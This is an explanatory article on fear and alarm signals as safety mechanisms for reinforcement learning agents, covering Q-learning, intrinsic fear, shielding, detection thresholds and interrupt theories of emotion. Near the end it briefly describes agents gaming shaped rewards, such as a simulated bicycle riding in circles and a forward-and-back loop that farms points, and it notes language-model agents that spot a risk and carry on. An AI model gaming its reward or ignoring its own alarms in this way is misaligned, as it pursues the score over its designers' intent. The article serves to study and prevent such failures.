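# Engineered fear and alarm signals as safety mechanisms for learning agents

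## What a fear signal is and how learning agents use one

A fear signal is a number that rises with expected harm and changes what an agent learns, does or attends to. Engineers build such signals into robots, game-playing programs and software agents that run on language models, to keep them away from catastrophes. A catastrophe here is a state or event that the designers have labelled as one the agent should almost never reach. The name "fear signal" comes from fear in animals, which starts before the injury and interrupts whatever the animal was doing. It refers only to this function and does not imply that the program feels afraid.

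Much of the work is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. A small example will introduce its main terms.

### Trial and error on a ledge

In a simple example, a robot stands on a ledge five paces wide, with position 1 against a wall and position 5 at the edge. At each step it moves one pace inward or outward and earns points equal to the number of its new position. If it steps outward from position 5, it falls and the run ends. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar problem, in which a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands and dies if it goes over the top.

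The robot's position is its state, the step is its action, and the points are its reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The robot should collect many points over time, not just on the next step, so designers add up future rewards, multiplying each one by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, ten points two steps from now count as 8.1, and a loss twenty steps ahead counts as about an eighth of its full value.

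A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the discounted total that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Given correct Q-values, the best policy is simply to pick the action with the largest one. The algorithm known as Q-learning estimates them from experience. After each step it computes a target from the reward r and the new state s′:

target = r + γ × (largest Q-value available in s′)

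The algorithm then moves the old estimate part of the way towards that target. Suppose the robot steps from position 4 to position 5 and earns 5 points, and its current estimate for the best action at position 5 is 40. The target is 5 + 0.9 × 40 = 41. If the old estimate was 31 and the algorithm moves it a tenth of the way to the target, the new estimate is 32. A fall has no next state, so its target is only the reward for falling.

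Value estimates therefore improve first in the states just before a reward, then in earlier ones. A worked example in the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a single reward of 1 at the end of a short corridor. The last state before the reward gets a value of 1 in the first run, the state before that reaches 0.9 in the second, and the one before that reaches 0.81 in the third.

If a robot always took the action with the highest estimate, it would never discover whether another was better, so it takes a random action on a small fraction of steps, which is called exploration. Many systems also keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which the algorithm draws random samples for training. The buffer lets the algorithm use each experience several times and stops runs of near-identical moments from dominating an update. In large problems, such as control from camera images,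 no table can hold a Q-value for every state, so a neural network estimates the values instead.

### Why a large penalty for falling may not be enough

The obvious remedy, a reward of, say, −1,000 for a fall, has no effect until the robot has fallen at least once. That is harmless in a simulator, but a fall from a real ledge may destroy the robot. *Emotions and desires as interrupts*, a book chapter on the computational side of emotion, concludes more generally that trial and error is a poor way to learn self-preservation, because an agent can't learn from a mistake that kills it.

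The penalty also doesn't necessarily keep the robot away from the edge after it has fallen. The Q-learning target uses only the value of the best next action, which at position 5 is a step inward. The −1,000 lowers the estimate for stepping outward from position 5, but not the estimates for steps that lead to position 5. On a ledge without slips, the robot therefore learns to move back and forth between positions 4 and 5, where the points are, and it would do the same if the penalty were a million. This is dangerous while the robot is still exploring. If it acts at random on a tenth of its steps, and half of those random steps go outward, it falls on one in twenty of its steps from position 5. On a slippery ledge, where an inward step sometimes slides outward, the penalty also lowers the estimates for steps that lead to the edge.

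Neural networks can also forget what they learned about a danger. A table keeps its entry for the outward step at position 5 until the robot tries that step again, but a network uses the same internal parameters for every state. Suppose the replay buffer holds the last 10,000 steps and the robot now falls only once in 50,000. Most of the time the buffer contains no falls, though it holds thousands of steps from positions 1 to 4 in which moving outward was rewarded. Training on those steps can raise the network's estimate for moving outward at position 5 as well. In experiments by Lipton and colleagues, agents kept returning to known catastrophes for as long as training continued. They observe that a large negative reward stops working once the falls have left the buffer. An unlimited buffer only slows the forgetting, because falls make up an ever smaller share of the data.

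### A detector joined to an effect

A fear signal has a detector, which estimates how close harm is, and an effect, which determines what that estimate changes in the agent. The penalty for falling combines these two functions. Because the detector is separate, designers can train it on its own data or write it by hand, and it can respond in danger states, the states from which a catastrophe can follow within a few steps.

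*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) reviews 52 papers and uses the same distinction, classifying them by what elicits an emotion and what the emotion then does. Some robots derive fear from collisions. One system uses the worst Q-value it has recorded for a state, and another simulates a few steps ahead and looks for outcomes worse than its current estimates. The effects range from an extra term in the reward to a change in the choice of action. In some systems the emotion doesn't influence learning or behaviour, so under the definition used here they have a detector but no fear signal.

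The label "fear" matters little to how such a signal works. For one robot in the survey, Williams and colleagues trained a navigation system with two internal units that could adjust its settings. One unit came to respond to pain and novelty and to slow the robot down, and the researchers called it "fear" only afterwards. Many of the 52 papers report faster learning or fewer collisions, but Moerland and colleagues found that most groups had built their own test world and that no group had reproduced another's. The survey is therefore better evidence that such designs can work than that any one of them beats another.

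### Where the effect acts: learning, action or attention

When the effect acts on learning, it is a penalty. The algorithm subtracts the detector's output, multiplied by a weight, from the Q-learning target. If the detector gives position 5 a danger score of 0.8 and the weight is 10, the target of 41 in the earlier example drops to 33. This discourages the robot from going near the edge even on runs in which it does not fall, which the plain −1,000 did not do. In the method of Lipton and colleagues, the designers only have to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened, and the detector learns from the steps that led up to it. The drawbacks are that some catastrophes must happen first and that nothing blocks a dangerous step while the agent is still learning.

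A penalty also lets an agent cause harm when the reward is large enough. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the penalty's weight as the price of violating a safety limit, and a parcel worth 50 points at position 5 would easily outweigh a penalty of 8. Some algorithms adjust the weight automatically, raising it while the agent's expected harm exceeds a set limit and lowering it when expected harm is below the limit. Even then, the limit usually applies to an average. A robot arm whose motors can suffer permanent damage from a single overload needs a limit that holds at every step, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that engineers often enforce such limits with a filter outside the learning algorithm.

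That filter affects action through a veto or a takeover. On the ledge, a veto removes the outward step whenever the robot stands at position 5, so the robot never falls, even on its first day. This works only because somebody already knew where the edge was and where each step leads. The method in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise guarantees safety throughout training only if the number of states is finite and the designers know the safety-relevant part of the environment's behaviour.

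A takeover needs a second policy that can bring the agent back to safety. *RECREG* (2026) trains a task policy, which pursues reward, alongside a backup policy. The task policy acts as long as the method estimates that the backup policy could keep the risk within a chosen bound from the agent's current state. Otherwise, the backup policy acts instead. The method learns this set of states during training, which requires less work from the designers than mapping the ledge. However, it assumes that every run begins inside the set, so it provides no safe fallback for a robot that starts at position 5 on ice.

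The signal can also act on attention or goals as an interrupt, suspending the current plan and turning the agent's sensing and computation towards the hazard. Herbert Simon proposed this role for emotion in the 1960s. If the ledge starts to shake, the robot stops counting points, checks its footing and adopts the goal of reaching the wall. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* uses this interruption to distinguish fear from threat detection, since an agent may detect a threat, weigh its importance and urgency, and carry on. Moerland and colleagues describe a simple version in a social robot named Maggie. When Maggie's fear is active, it replaces the robot's dominant drive, and the robot learns a separate set of action values for that condition. Using an interrupt requires deciding in advance which events justify stopping and what should replace the abandoned plan. The interrupt need not specify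 which actions are safe, provided the agent has a ready-made response or enough time to work one out.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A penalty can use the detector's output directly. A veto, takeover or interrupt requires a yes-or-no decision, so designers choose a threshold, and an alarm occurs when the signal crosses it. An alarm is a hit if the danger is real and a false alarm if it isn't. Danger that raises no alarm is a miss.

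The number of hits can rise because the detector gets better at separating danger from safety, an ability called discrimination, or because the designers lower the threshold, which makes the same detector sound more often in both danger and safety. Psychologists measure discrimination with d′ ("d-prime"), the gap between the average score in danger and the average score in safety, divided by the scores' standard deviation. The illustrative figures below cover 1,000 steps, 100 of them dangerous, and assume that the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

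| Detector | d′ | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Safe steps without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, high threshold | 1.5 | 69 | 31 | 143 | 757 |
| Original, low threshold | 1.5 | 84 | 16 | 278 | 622 |
| Improved detector | 2.5 | 84 | 16 | 60 | 840 |

Lowering the threshold and improving the detector both produce 84 hits, so a test that counted only misses could not distinguish them. However, lowering the threshold produces 278 false alarms, compared with 60 for the improved detector.

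Whether a lower threshold is better depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do. Suppose a miss loses 100 units, a false alarm loses 1, and every hit averts the harm with no loss. The original detector then loses 3,243 units at the high threshold and only 1,878 at the low one. Under these assumptions an alarm is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 101, so a well-set detector may be wrong most of the times it sounds. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains the apparent excess of anxiety, pain and cough in this way, since responding does little harm and failing to respond to real danger can be disastrous. If each false alarm instead loses 20 units, perhaps because it halts a production line, the high threshold is better, with a loss of 5,960 units against 7,160 for the low one. The improved detector loses the least of the three in both cases, which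 fits Nesse's point that separating signal from noise more widely can cut false alarms without giving up safety.

The problem is harder when dangerous steps are rare. If the same 100 dangerous steps were spread over 100,000 steps instead of 1,000, the improved detector would still catch 84 of them, but it would also raise roughly 6,700 false alarms. Catastrophes are rare for a competent agent almost by definition, so a detector that looks excellent on a balanced test set can still interrupt the agent constantly in use.

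Experiments on people show that sensitivity and the decision threshold can change separately. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, volunteers under threat of an electric shock detected slightly more targets than when they were safe (a hit rate of 0.68 against 0.65). Their sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.55 to 1.66, with no evidence of a shift in threshold. A visual search study, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, found a pattern closer to the opposite. Participants in its "Bad" feedback condition made more false alarms than the control group, but d′ did not differ significantly between conditions. With twenty people in each group, the study could have been too small to detect a modest change in d′.

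In an artificial agent, designers can set the threshold directly. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave an agent an internal reward modelled on the early development of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear conditioning. The agent learned to avoid states that ended its run. Changing the threshold at which the fear response became active produced a range of behaviours that they compare to anxiety disorders.

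## The theory that emotions interrupt ongoing activity

Herbert Simon, an economist and early artificial intelligence researcher, developed the idea of emotion as an interrupt in response to a criticism by the psychologist Ulric Neisser. In 1963 Neisser had objected that human thinking begins in close association with feelings and nearly always serves several motives at once, while computer programs had no emotions and pursued a single goal. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) agreed that existing programs lacked these features and proposed mechanisms to provide them.

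### Why a queue of goals is not enough

Simon starts from the claim that the mind is a serial processor, doing only a few things at a time. People can attend to only a handful of items at once. Memorising one pair of nonsense syllables takes about 30 seconds, during which they can do little else. He also doubted that many parallel parts could produce coherent behaviour without a coordinator, which would itself have to work serially.

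A serial processor can organise its work as a hierarchy of goals. To walk to the 1400 block of a street, a person repeats two smaller routines, walking a block and crossing an intersection. Walking a block in turn consists of steps with the left and right foot. Everything the person does at a given moment serves the top goal. A routine ends when it succeeds, when the result is good enough, when time runs out or when the available methods have failed.

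An organism with several needs can fit them into this scheme by queuing them. If thirst arises during a hunt, drinking waits until the hunt is over. Simon says this works only if the needs together take up a small part of the available time and each enters the queue early enough. If a robot's current job may last another 40 minutes and finding a charger may then take 20 minutes, the robot has to queue charging while its battery has at least an hour left. Hunger likewise has to begin well before starvation, by a margin that depends on how much food the body stores and how long a search for food usually takes.

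Queuing fails when the wait is longer than the time left to act. Suppose the robot on the ledge has just begun a twelve-step survey at position 4 when the ledge starts to shake. The ledge will collapse in seven steps. The robot could reach the wall in three, but that goal would stay in the queue until the survey ended. Moving it to the front would not help, because the robot checks the queue only between jobs.

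Simon concluded that an organism facing such deadlines needs an interrupt system. Some processing must run almost continuously to detect conditions that call for a change of plan, either in parallel with the main activity or by taking frequent short turns on the same processor. This monitoring must also be able to set aside the current program, which the organism may resume later or abandon. Simple interrupts already existed in software. For example, EPAM, a simulation of rote learning, interrupted its learning whenever a new syllable came into view.

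### What triggers an interrupt and what follows it

Simon distinguished three kinds of urgent need in people. Events in the surroundings, such as a loud noise, may warn of danger, and people are most likely to notice them when they are intense and unexpected. Bodily needs interrupt what a person is doing when the body runs low on something it stores, such as water. Thirst, for example, grows with the hours since the last drink and becomes urgent at a threshold, much as a fear signal triggers an alarm. Associations in memory can also interrupt without any outside event, as when a thought makes someone anxious.

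An interrupting stimulus replaces the current goals with new ones, arouses the body and produces a feeling. Simon's theory deals almost entirely with the change of goals. He thought bodily arousal resulted from the interruption, because animals still display normal emotional behaviour after extensive damage to the nerve connections that control arousal. If he was right, a machine without bodily arousal could still have the part of emotion that the theory describes.

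Later experiments support the claim that emotional material takes attention away from a task. In *Précis on The Cognitive-Emotional Brain*, the neuroscientist Pessoa describes one in which volunteers held images in memory while distracting pictures appeared. They remembered worst when the pictures were emotional. The interruption only did harm in this task, since the pictures posed no danger.

Simon thought that interrupts are useful more often than not, partly because learning improves them. An organism can learn which stimuli should interrupt it and how to respond better to each. For example, a novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to attend to the road. With practice, the cyclist learns to talk and balance together, and the interruptions become rare. Early responses also tend to overcorrect, which causes new interruptions, but this happens less with practice.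 On this account, emotion is strongest in unfamiliar situations.

Learning can also make responses less suitable. When an interruption fails to prevent the harm, the pain may make the next response hastier. Simon also predicted that a strong drive would make an animal harder to interrupt, so a very hungry rat searching a maze for food should learn less about where it receives shocks than a mildly hungry one.

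Simon's main warning is that intense, persistent stimuli may keep interrupting after the response has begun, and so prevent any organised response to the original danger. For example, if every tremor of the ledge made the robot stop and replan its escape, the robot would not get away before the ledge collapsed.

### Colliding motives and alarm mechanisms

In *Why robots will have emotions* (1981), the philosopher Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher extended the theory from sudden events to conflicts among an agent's own motives. They observed that fulfilling or violating one motive, even only in imagination, can disturb the processes that other motives have started. For example, a robot carrying a fragile parcel might represent the possibility of dropping it, and this could disrupt its route planning before anything had gone wrong. Explaining such a disturbance requires an account of the agent's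 whole architecture, meaning its component processes and the connections between them.

The 1981 paper argued that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs mechanisms that make emotional states possible. Its title led some readers to think that robots need emotions to be intelligent, a reading Sloman (2004) rejected in *What Are Emotion Theories About?* In a newsgroup post titled *Emotions*, Sloman (1990) had distinguished having an emotion from feeling it, and said that feeling it would take additional mechanisms for self-monitoring.

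Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, describes an architecture with three layers that run at the same time. A reactive layer responds directly to what the agent senses, a deliberative layer compares possible actions before choosing one, and a third layer monitors and adjusts the agent's thinking. The architecture also has an alarm mechanism, which takes input from many parts of the system and can redirect the whole system within moments. Sloman uses the term for the detector and its effect as well as the moment of alarm.

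The alarm mechanism has to be fast, so it matches patterns instead of reasoning. Sloman calls it "stupid", meaning that it will make mistakes, although training can improve it. Frequent mistakes would wreck any long calculation, so the architecture also has an attention filter with a variable threshold. The threshold rises during urgent and intricate work to keep out minor interruptions, but a strong enough alarm can still get through. The filter offers some protection against the endless interruption that Simon feared, but the agent is also most likely to miss a weak signal of real danger when it is busiest.

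Sloman was unsure how much of this applies to software agents. An agent without a body can't step on a loose rock, so it has no use for an alarm that detects a loss of balance. But events inside a computer can also move quickly, such as when system administrators are fighting off intruders, and Sloman thought that software agents might need fast reactions too.

### Signals that hold an agent in a mode

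An interrupt stops the current activity, but something must also keep the agent on the new one. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, proposed that emotions do both. They describe the mind as a collection of partly independent processes, each with its own goal, that exchange two kinds of message. Ordinary messages have content, such as a command or a fact about the world. Emotion signals, which have none, spread through the whole system as a hormone does, switch some processes on and others off, and put the system into one of a few modes.

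Oatley and Johnson-Laird give the example of a person watching television alone at home who hears a door open. The fright interrupts the viewing, and the person stays vigilant for some time after the noise has stopped. Their theory goes beyond Simon's by adding that the mode maintains the new priority until the person has dealt with it or given it up.

Each mode also prepares a different response. Anxiety arises when something threatens self-preservation, and it prepares the agent to stop, watch its surroundings closely and perhaps escape. Anger arises when an obstacle blocks a plan, and it prepares the agent to try harder or attack. A locked door and a crumbling ledge both give a robot reason to interrupt its plan, but trying harder makes sense only at the door.

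An emotion signal has no content, so the system can react without a planner interpreting it first. But the agent must then find the cause by other means, and Oatley and Johnson-Laird note that people can feel bad without being able to say why. They also acknowledge that researchers would need to simulate such a system before fully specifying how it works.

### Component or by-product

Simon used "emotion" to mean the interrupt mechanism itself, so in his sense an engineer who builds the mechanism has built an emotion. Sloman uses the word for the disturbed states that such mechanisms can produce, and regards many of these states as side-effects of limited resources. An agent with faster reasoning and more complete information would have less need for a crude mechanism to override its reasoning.

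Sloman disputes the neurologist Antonio Damasio's inference that intelligence requires emotion. Damasio based it on some patients with frontal-lobe damage who lost certain emotions and also the ability to manage their lives. Sloman replies that the injury may have destroyed a mechanism for controlling attention on which both depend. He compares this to a computer that runs several programs at once and can start "thrashing", spending more time moving data in and out of memory than doing useful work. A fault that restricted it to one program at a time would end the thrashing and also the benefits of running several programs, but nobody would infer that computers need thrashing. The comparison shows that Damasio's conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, though the conclusion may still be true.

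Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), three researchers at IBM, took the opposite side in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, arguing that designers should build emotion as a component. They gave it four functions: coordinating the layers of the system, allowing flexible responses to new situations, helping the agent learn what its experiences mean, and acquiring and pursuing learned goals. Without it, they argued, designers would have to foresee every conflict between processes and write a response for each.

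Their alternative relies on two general quantities, arousal and valence. Arousal measures how strongly a situation activates the system, and attention narrows as arousal rises. Valence measures whether the situation is good or bad for the agent's goals. A situation that no designer foresaw would still have some arousal and valence, so it could still influence what the agent does. Alvarado and colleagues add that good moods help people learn and solve problems, which a theory built on alarms and conflicts over resources explains poorly.

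This dispute is partly about words. Sloman agrees that some agents need alarms, and the IBM researchers concede that renaming a coordinating process doesn't change its function. Sloman also accepts that some emotions, such as aggression in defence of a nest, have an important biological function, so the researchers exaggerate his position when they report that he denies emotion any direct causal role in behaviour.

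It remains unclear whether an agent would work better with one general signal that all its parts can use or with several specialised alarms, each with its own response. The general signal should cope better with surprises, while specialised alarms should be easier to test and correct. Evidence from brain injuries and human moods can't settle which is better for a machine, because a machine need not share the constraints under which brains evolved.

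The philosopher Henry Moss doubts that either design would give a machine anything like animal emotion. *Genes, affect, and reason* (Moss, 2016) argues that human emotions depend on hormones, bodies and a long history of selection for survival and reproduction, and that a robot without these would have emotions "in name only". One of Moss's examples is Kismet, a social robot with an artificial version of disgust that signals rejection of an unwanted stimulus. Human disgust evolved to keep people from swallowing toxins and involves nausea and gagging, but Kismet has no digestive system. If its job were to collect animal waste, it would have to approach something that disgusts people.

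None of this stops the signal from working, and Moss accepts that robots could use such evaluations to guide their behaviour. The Kismet example also shows that designers should base a robot's alarms on what can harm that robot or the people around it rather than on a list of human fears. Moss predicts that weighing the fun of running against the risk of a fall would overwhelm a robot minding children. But Moss imagines a programmer entering all the options by hand, so the argument doesn't apply directly to systems that learn from data.

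Sloman suggests a broad definition, on which an agent is afraid when some part of it registers a harm that it has to stay away from, flee or stop. This definition might fit any architecture, so an insect, a rabbit and a person could all meet it even if they shared no mechanisms.

### A fast route for threats in the brain

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argued that brains have something close to Sloman's fast alarm. He proposed that information about a threat can reach the amygdala by a short route that bypasses the slower, more detailed analysis in the cortex, the outer part of the brain. In the best-known animal evidence, rats could still learn to fear a tone paired with a shock after surgeons had destroyed their auditory cortex, but not after damage to the relay stations that sound signals reach before the cortex.

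For vision, the proposed route runs from the retina to the amygdala through two relay stations deep in the brain, the superior colliculus and the pulvinar. Pessoa disputes this account, arguing that the brain doesn't process emotional images qualitatively faster than others. It also uses fine as well as coarse visual detail to process them, whereas a crude shortcut should carry mainly coarse detail. And rapid, unconscious detection of emotional images doesn't require the amygdala. With Ralph Adolphs, Pessoa proposed instead that visual information travels quickly along many routes at once, and that the pulvinar helps coordinate them through loops with the cortex. These objections apply to vision, not to the findings on rats and sounds.

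Pessoa also disputes the idea that threat detection is automatic. Researchers have repeatedly reported that some kind of emotional processing needs no attention, and others have then found that it gets worse when people are busy with something else. Pessoa therefore prefers to ask how much a given ability declines as mental resources shrink. Some detection is very efficient and declines little, but all of it uses some of those resources.

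A study by Dean Mobbs and colleagues, which Pessoa describes, also counts against a self-contained fear module. Volunteers lay in a brain scanner with one foot in a box and watched what they believed was live video of a tarantula in the box's compartments. The closer the spider was to the foot, the more activity rose in several brain regions, including a part of the prefrontal cortex that belongs to the brain's attention network. This is how a fear signal should behave, but the regions involved also do other work.

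Neuroscientists still debate whether animals have a separate fast route. Either way, engineers have a reason to run a quick monitor beside a slow planner, because the planner may not finish before a deadline.

### Four design requirements

An agent that relies on interrupts needs continuous monitoring that uses little computation. How often it must check depends on its lead time, the number of steps between an alarm and the harm it warns of. On the shaking ledge, the collapse comes seven steps after the first tremor. If the robot checks for tremors every two steps, the alarm comes at most two steps late and leaves a lead time of at least five. If switching tasks takes one step and reaching the wall takes three, the robot escapes. If it checks every four steps, the lead time may be as short as three, and the robot may fall. The checks must use little computation because they compete with the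 robot's other work. Pessoa's findings on limited capacity suggest reserving some computing power for them, since monitoring may otherwise get worse when the main task becomes demanding.

The alarm must also be able to interrupt what the agent is doing. If a warning is only added to the list of goals, the agent still has Simon's original queue, and some language-model agents do identify a risk and then carry on. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* points out that an interrupt would be useless if the agent could weaken it whenever it was inconvenient, and compares this to switching off a fire alarm because it is too loud. Too many interrupts also do damage, because they can stop a plan whose long-term value the alarm mechanism can't assess. Sloman's variable filter is one compromise, as long as the agent can't raise the threshold high enough to block a serious alarm.

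Once the agent has stopped, it needs a useful response. Animals have ready-made ones, such as freezing and fleeing, but the response must suit the hazard. A robot that froze on a collapsing ledge would fall with it. The response should also do little harm if the alarm is false. Walking to the wall meets this condition, but jumping down to a lower ledge might not. To avoid the repeated interruptions that Simon described, the agent can ignore further alarms about the same hazard while its response is working, unless the danger grows or changes.

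Finally, to resume its work, the agent has to store its place in the interrupted program at every level of the hierarchy, so that the robot can return to the seventh step of its survey instead of starting again. It also needs a rule for ending the emergency. Alvarado and colleagues argue that any system able to raise emotion must be able to lower it, as the body does when stress hormones eventually trigger the processes that calm it down. With a single threshold of 0.8, a danger score hovering around that value would repeatedly start and stop the emergency. Designers can avoid this by starting the response at 0.8 and ending it only when the score falls below 0.5. Before resuming, the agent should check that the old plan still makes sense, because the robot should abandon the survey if, for example, position 4 has fallen away.

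## Subtracting predicted danger from the agent's reward

A penalty on predicted danger, unlike an interrupt, needs no emergency response or rule for resuming work afterwards. The best-known version is intrinsic fear, which Lipton and colleagues published in 2016 and revised in 2018. They designed it for deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use neural networks for Q-learning and tend to forget catastrophes.

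### The intrinsic fear algorithm

The agent trains two networks together. One estimates Q-values. The other, the fear model, is a classifier that takes a state and gives a score between 0 and 1 for the danger of a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. The designers choose the fear radius and the fear factor, λ. The algorithm multiplies the score by λ and subtracts the result from the agent's reward.

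At the start the replay buffer is empty, and so are two further lists, one for danger states and one for safe states. The algorithm then repeats four operations at every step:

1. The agent takes a random action with a small probability, and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. It stores the result in the replay buffer.
2. If the step ended in a catastrophe, the algorithm adds the last states of the run to the danger list, as many as the fear radius, and all earlier states of the run to the safe list. A run shorter than the fear radius goes into the danger list as a whole.
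3. The algorithm draws a random sample from the replay buffer and moves the Q-values towards targets that include the fear penalty.
4. It draws another sample, half from the danger list and half from the safe list, and trains the fear model to output 1 for danger states and 0 for safe ones.

For a step that leads to a new state s′, the target is

target = r + γ × (largest Q-value available in s′) − λ × F(s′)

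where F(s′) is the fear model's score. (Lipton and colleagues leave out γ when they write this formula, although their formula for ordinary Q-learning includes it.) A catastrophe has no next state, so its target is r − λ, as if the score were 1.

Suppose the robot on the ledge visits positions 3, 4, 3, 4 and 5 and then falls. With a fear radius of 2, the last two positions, 4 and 5, go into the danger list, and 3, 4 and 3 go into the safe list. Position 5 appears only in the danger list, so its score approaches 1, while the score of position 3 approaches 0. Position 4 is half of the danger list and a third of the safe list, so its score approaches ½ ÷ (½ + ⅓) = 0.6. With λ = 10, the target for stepping from 4 to 5 drops from the earlier 41 to 31, and the target for stepping from 3 to 4 drops by 6.

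The half-and-half sampling protects the fear model from forgetting. Falls become rare in the replay buffer as the agent improves, but danger states still make up half of the fear model's training data. In the published algorithm, the two lists also grow only when a run ends in a catastrophe, so an agent that stops falling can't add thousands of safe steps to them.

The same sampling makes the score higher than the true probability when danger states are rare. Suppose danger states make up 1% of the states in the two lists. A state that belongs in the danger list on 1% of visits has average danger, but balanced sampling gives it a score of 0.5. A state that belongs there on 10% of visits gets 0.92. The fear model can still rank states correctly, but because λ multiplies these inflated scores, a suitable λ is hard to work out in advance.

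New agents also fail so quickly that nearly every state gets labeled dangerous. In Cart-Pole, a standard test in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the first runs all lasted fewer than 20 steps. A fear radius of 20 therefore put every state on the danger list, and training broke down. Lipton and colleagues solved this by raising the penalty's weight linearly from zero to λ. If λ is 40 and the increase takes 1,000 steps, the weight at step 250 is 10.

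### How much reward the penalty can cost

A penalty for being near danger may also keep an agent from doing its job. Theorem 1 of Lipton and colleagues limits this loss when a good agent has little reason to go near danger. Let ε be the chance that the best policy for the original reward is in a danger state at a given step. The cautious policy, meaning the best one under the penalised reward, then satisfies

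average reward of the cautious policy ≥ average reward of the original best policy − λ × ε

Both sides use only the original reward. The inequality holds because the penalty is at most λ and applies on a share ε of the original best policy's steps, so it lowers that policy's score by at most λε. The cautious policy is the best under the penalised reward, so it scores at least as well there. Removing the penalty cannot lower its score.

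The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the fear model gives a score of zero to states outside the danger zone, and that learning finds the cautious policy. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01 per step. Lipton and colleagues used λ = 40 in Adventure Seeker, their hill-climbing problem. At that value, the bound rules nothing out once ε reaches 0.025, because it is then at least 1 and no policy can lose more than 1 per step. The actual loss can still be small, although the theorem does not guarantee it. For example, an agent that stays at a height of about 0.90 instead of 0.95 loses only 0.05 per step.

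The bound also guarantees little when the reward lies next to the danger. On the ledge without slips, the best policy moves back and forth between positions 4 and 5, which are both danger states, so ε is 1. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber that earns more reward for a closer shave, which would have to work near the skin all day. The bound is much more useful for a delivery robot that seldom needs the stairs.

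Theorem 2 allows for errors in the fear model. The possible loss grows with λ and with the fear model's average error over the states that the agent visits. With probability at least 1 − δ, this average error is at most

3,200 × (VC + ln(1/δ)) / N

where N is the number of training examples and VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the chosen type of classifier is. More data therefore helps, but the constant is so large that the formula has little practical use. For a VC dimension of 100, it takes about 33 million examples to guarantee an average error below 0.01 with 95% probability. A guarantee that improves in proportion to N also normally requires that some classifier of the chosen type could label every example correctly. None can if the same state lands in both lists, as position 4 did.

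The theorem lets the agent plan with a smaller discount factor than the true one. Errors in the fear model then add up over fewer steps, but the agent neglects distant rewards. Each update to the fear model also changes where the agent goes, while the training data come from where it went before. An appendix adds a term for this shift, multiplied by λ/(1 − γ), where γ is the planning discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 50 for λ = 0.5 and 4,000 for λ = 40.

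Neither theorem limits the number of catastrophes. Both concern reward, and a policy can earn nearly the best possible reward while failing regularly if each failure reduces the reward only slightly. Theorem 1 also describes a policy after learning has finished, so it does not cover catastrophes during training.

### Results in five simulated environments

In Adventure Seeker, the player's position is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward at each step equals the position. Each move shifts the player by 0.01, plus random noise of about the same size. The solution is to climb when below a certain height and descend when above it. Plain DQNs found this rule quickly, but with further training they kept switching between following it and always climbing. Lipton and colleagues gave the other agents a fear radius of 5, a fear factor of 40 and a phase-in of 1,000 steps. They all stopped falling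 within 14 runs.

In Cart-Pole, where the agent earns 1 point per step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen, results depended heavily on the fear radius. When Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred failures, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for a typical DQN, but others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model signalled danger only in the last five steps before each failure. By then the agent could not save the pole whatever it did, so the penalty gave it no reason to prefer one action over another.

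On the better runs, the fear model often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5. Lipton and colleagues suspected that these intermediate scores helped by separating mild from imminent danger. They increased the radius to 20 so that more states could appear in both lists, and phased in the penalty over a million steps. Agents with intrinsic fear then failed far less often than plain DQNs. Identical settings had produced both good and bad agents, which is a reason to judge such methods on many training runs.

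Lipton and colleagues tried a simpler remedy for forgetting, replaying catastrophes more often, but it did not improve on the plain DQN. They concluded that the agent seems to need a danger zone around the catastrophe. As on the ledge without slips, replaying a failure mainly lowers the value of the last step before it, and in Cart-Pole it is usually too late to prevent the failure at that step.

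The other three tests were Atari video games, in which every lost life counted as a catastrophe. The fear radius was 5 and the fear factor 0.5. Intrinsic fear clearly improved results in Asteroids, where the player shoots rocks and must avoid hitting them. In Freeway, the player scores only by getting a chicken across a busy road. A plain DQN that explored at random scored nothing in a few thousand runs, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. The penalty gave the agent feedback long before it had earned any points, so this result is better evidence of faster learning than of safety. In Seaquest, the agent with intrinsic fear earned more points than the DQN but lost lives about as often, perhaps because it traded lives for points.

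These results are now mainly of historical interest. The experiments used plain DQNs as the baseline, and every catastrophe was simulated. The results still support the claim that a separate classifier trained on balanced data can preserve a warning that the Q-network would forget.

### Why the penalty can change the best policy

Designers have often used extra rewards to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping, but these have sometimes taught agents the wrong thing. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

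Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a numerical example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. An agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. A designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal, so the agent now gains 2 points for a step forward and still loses 1 for a step back. Going forward and back earns it 1 point each time. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this for long enough collects more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

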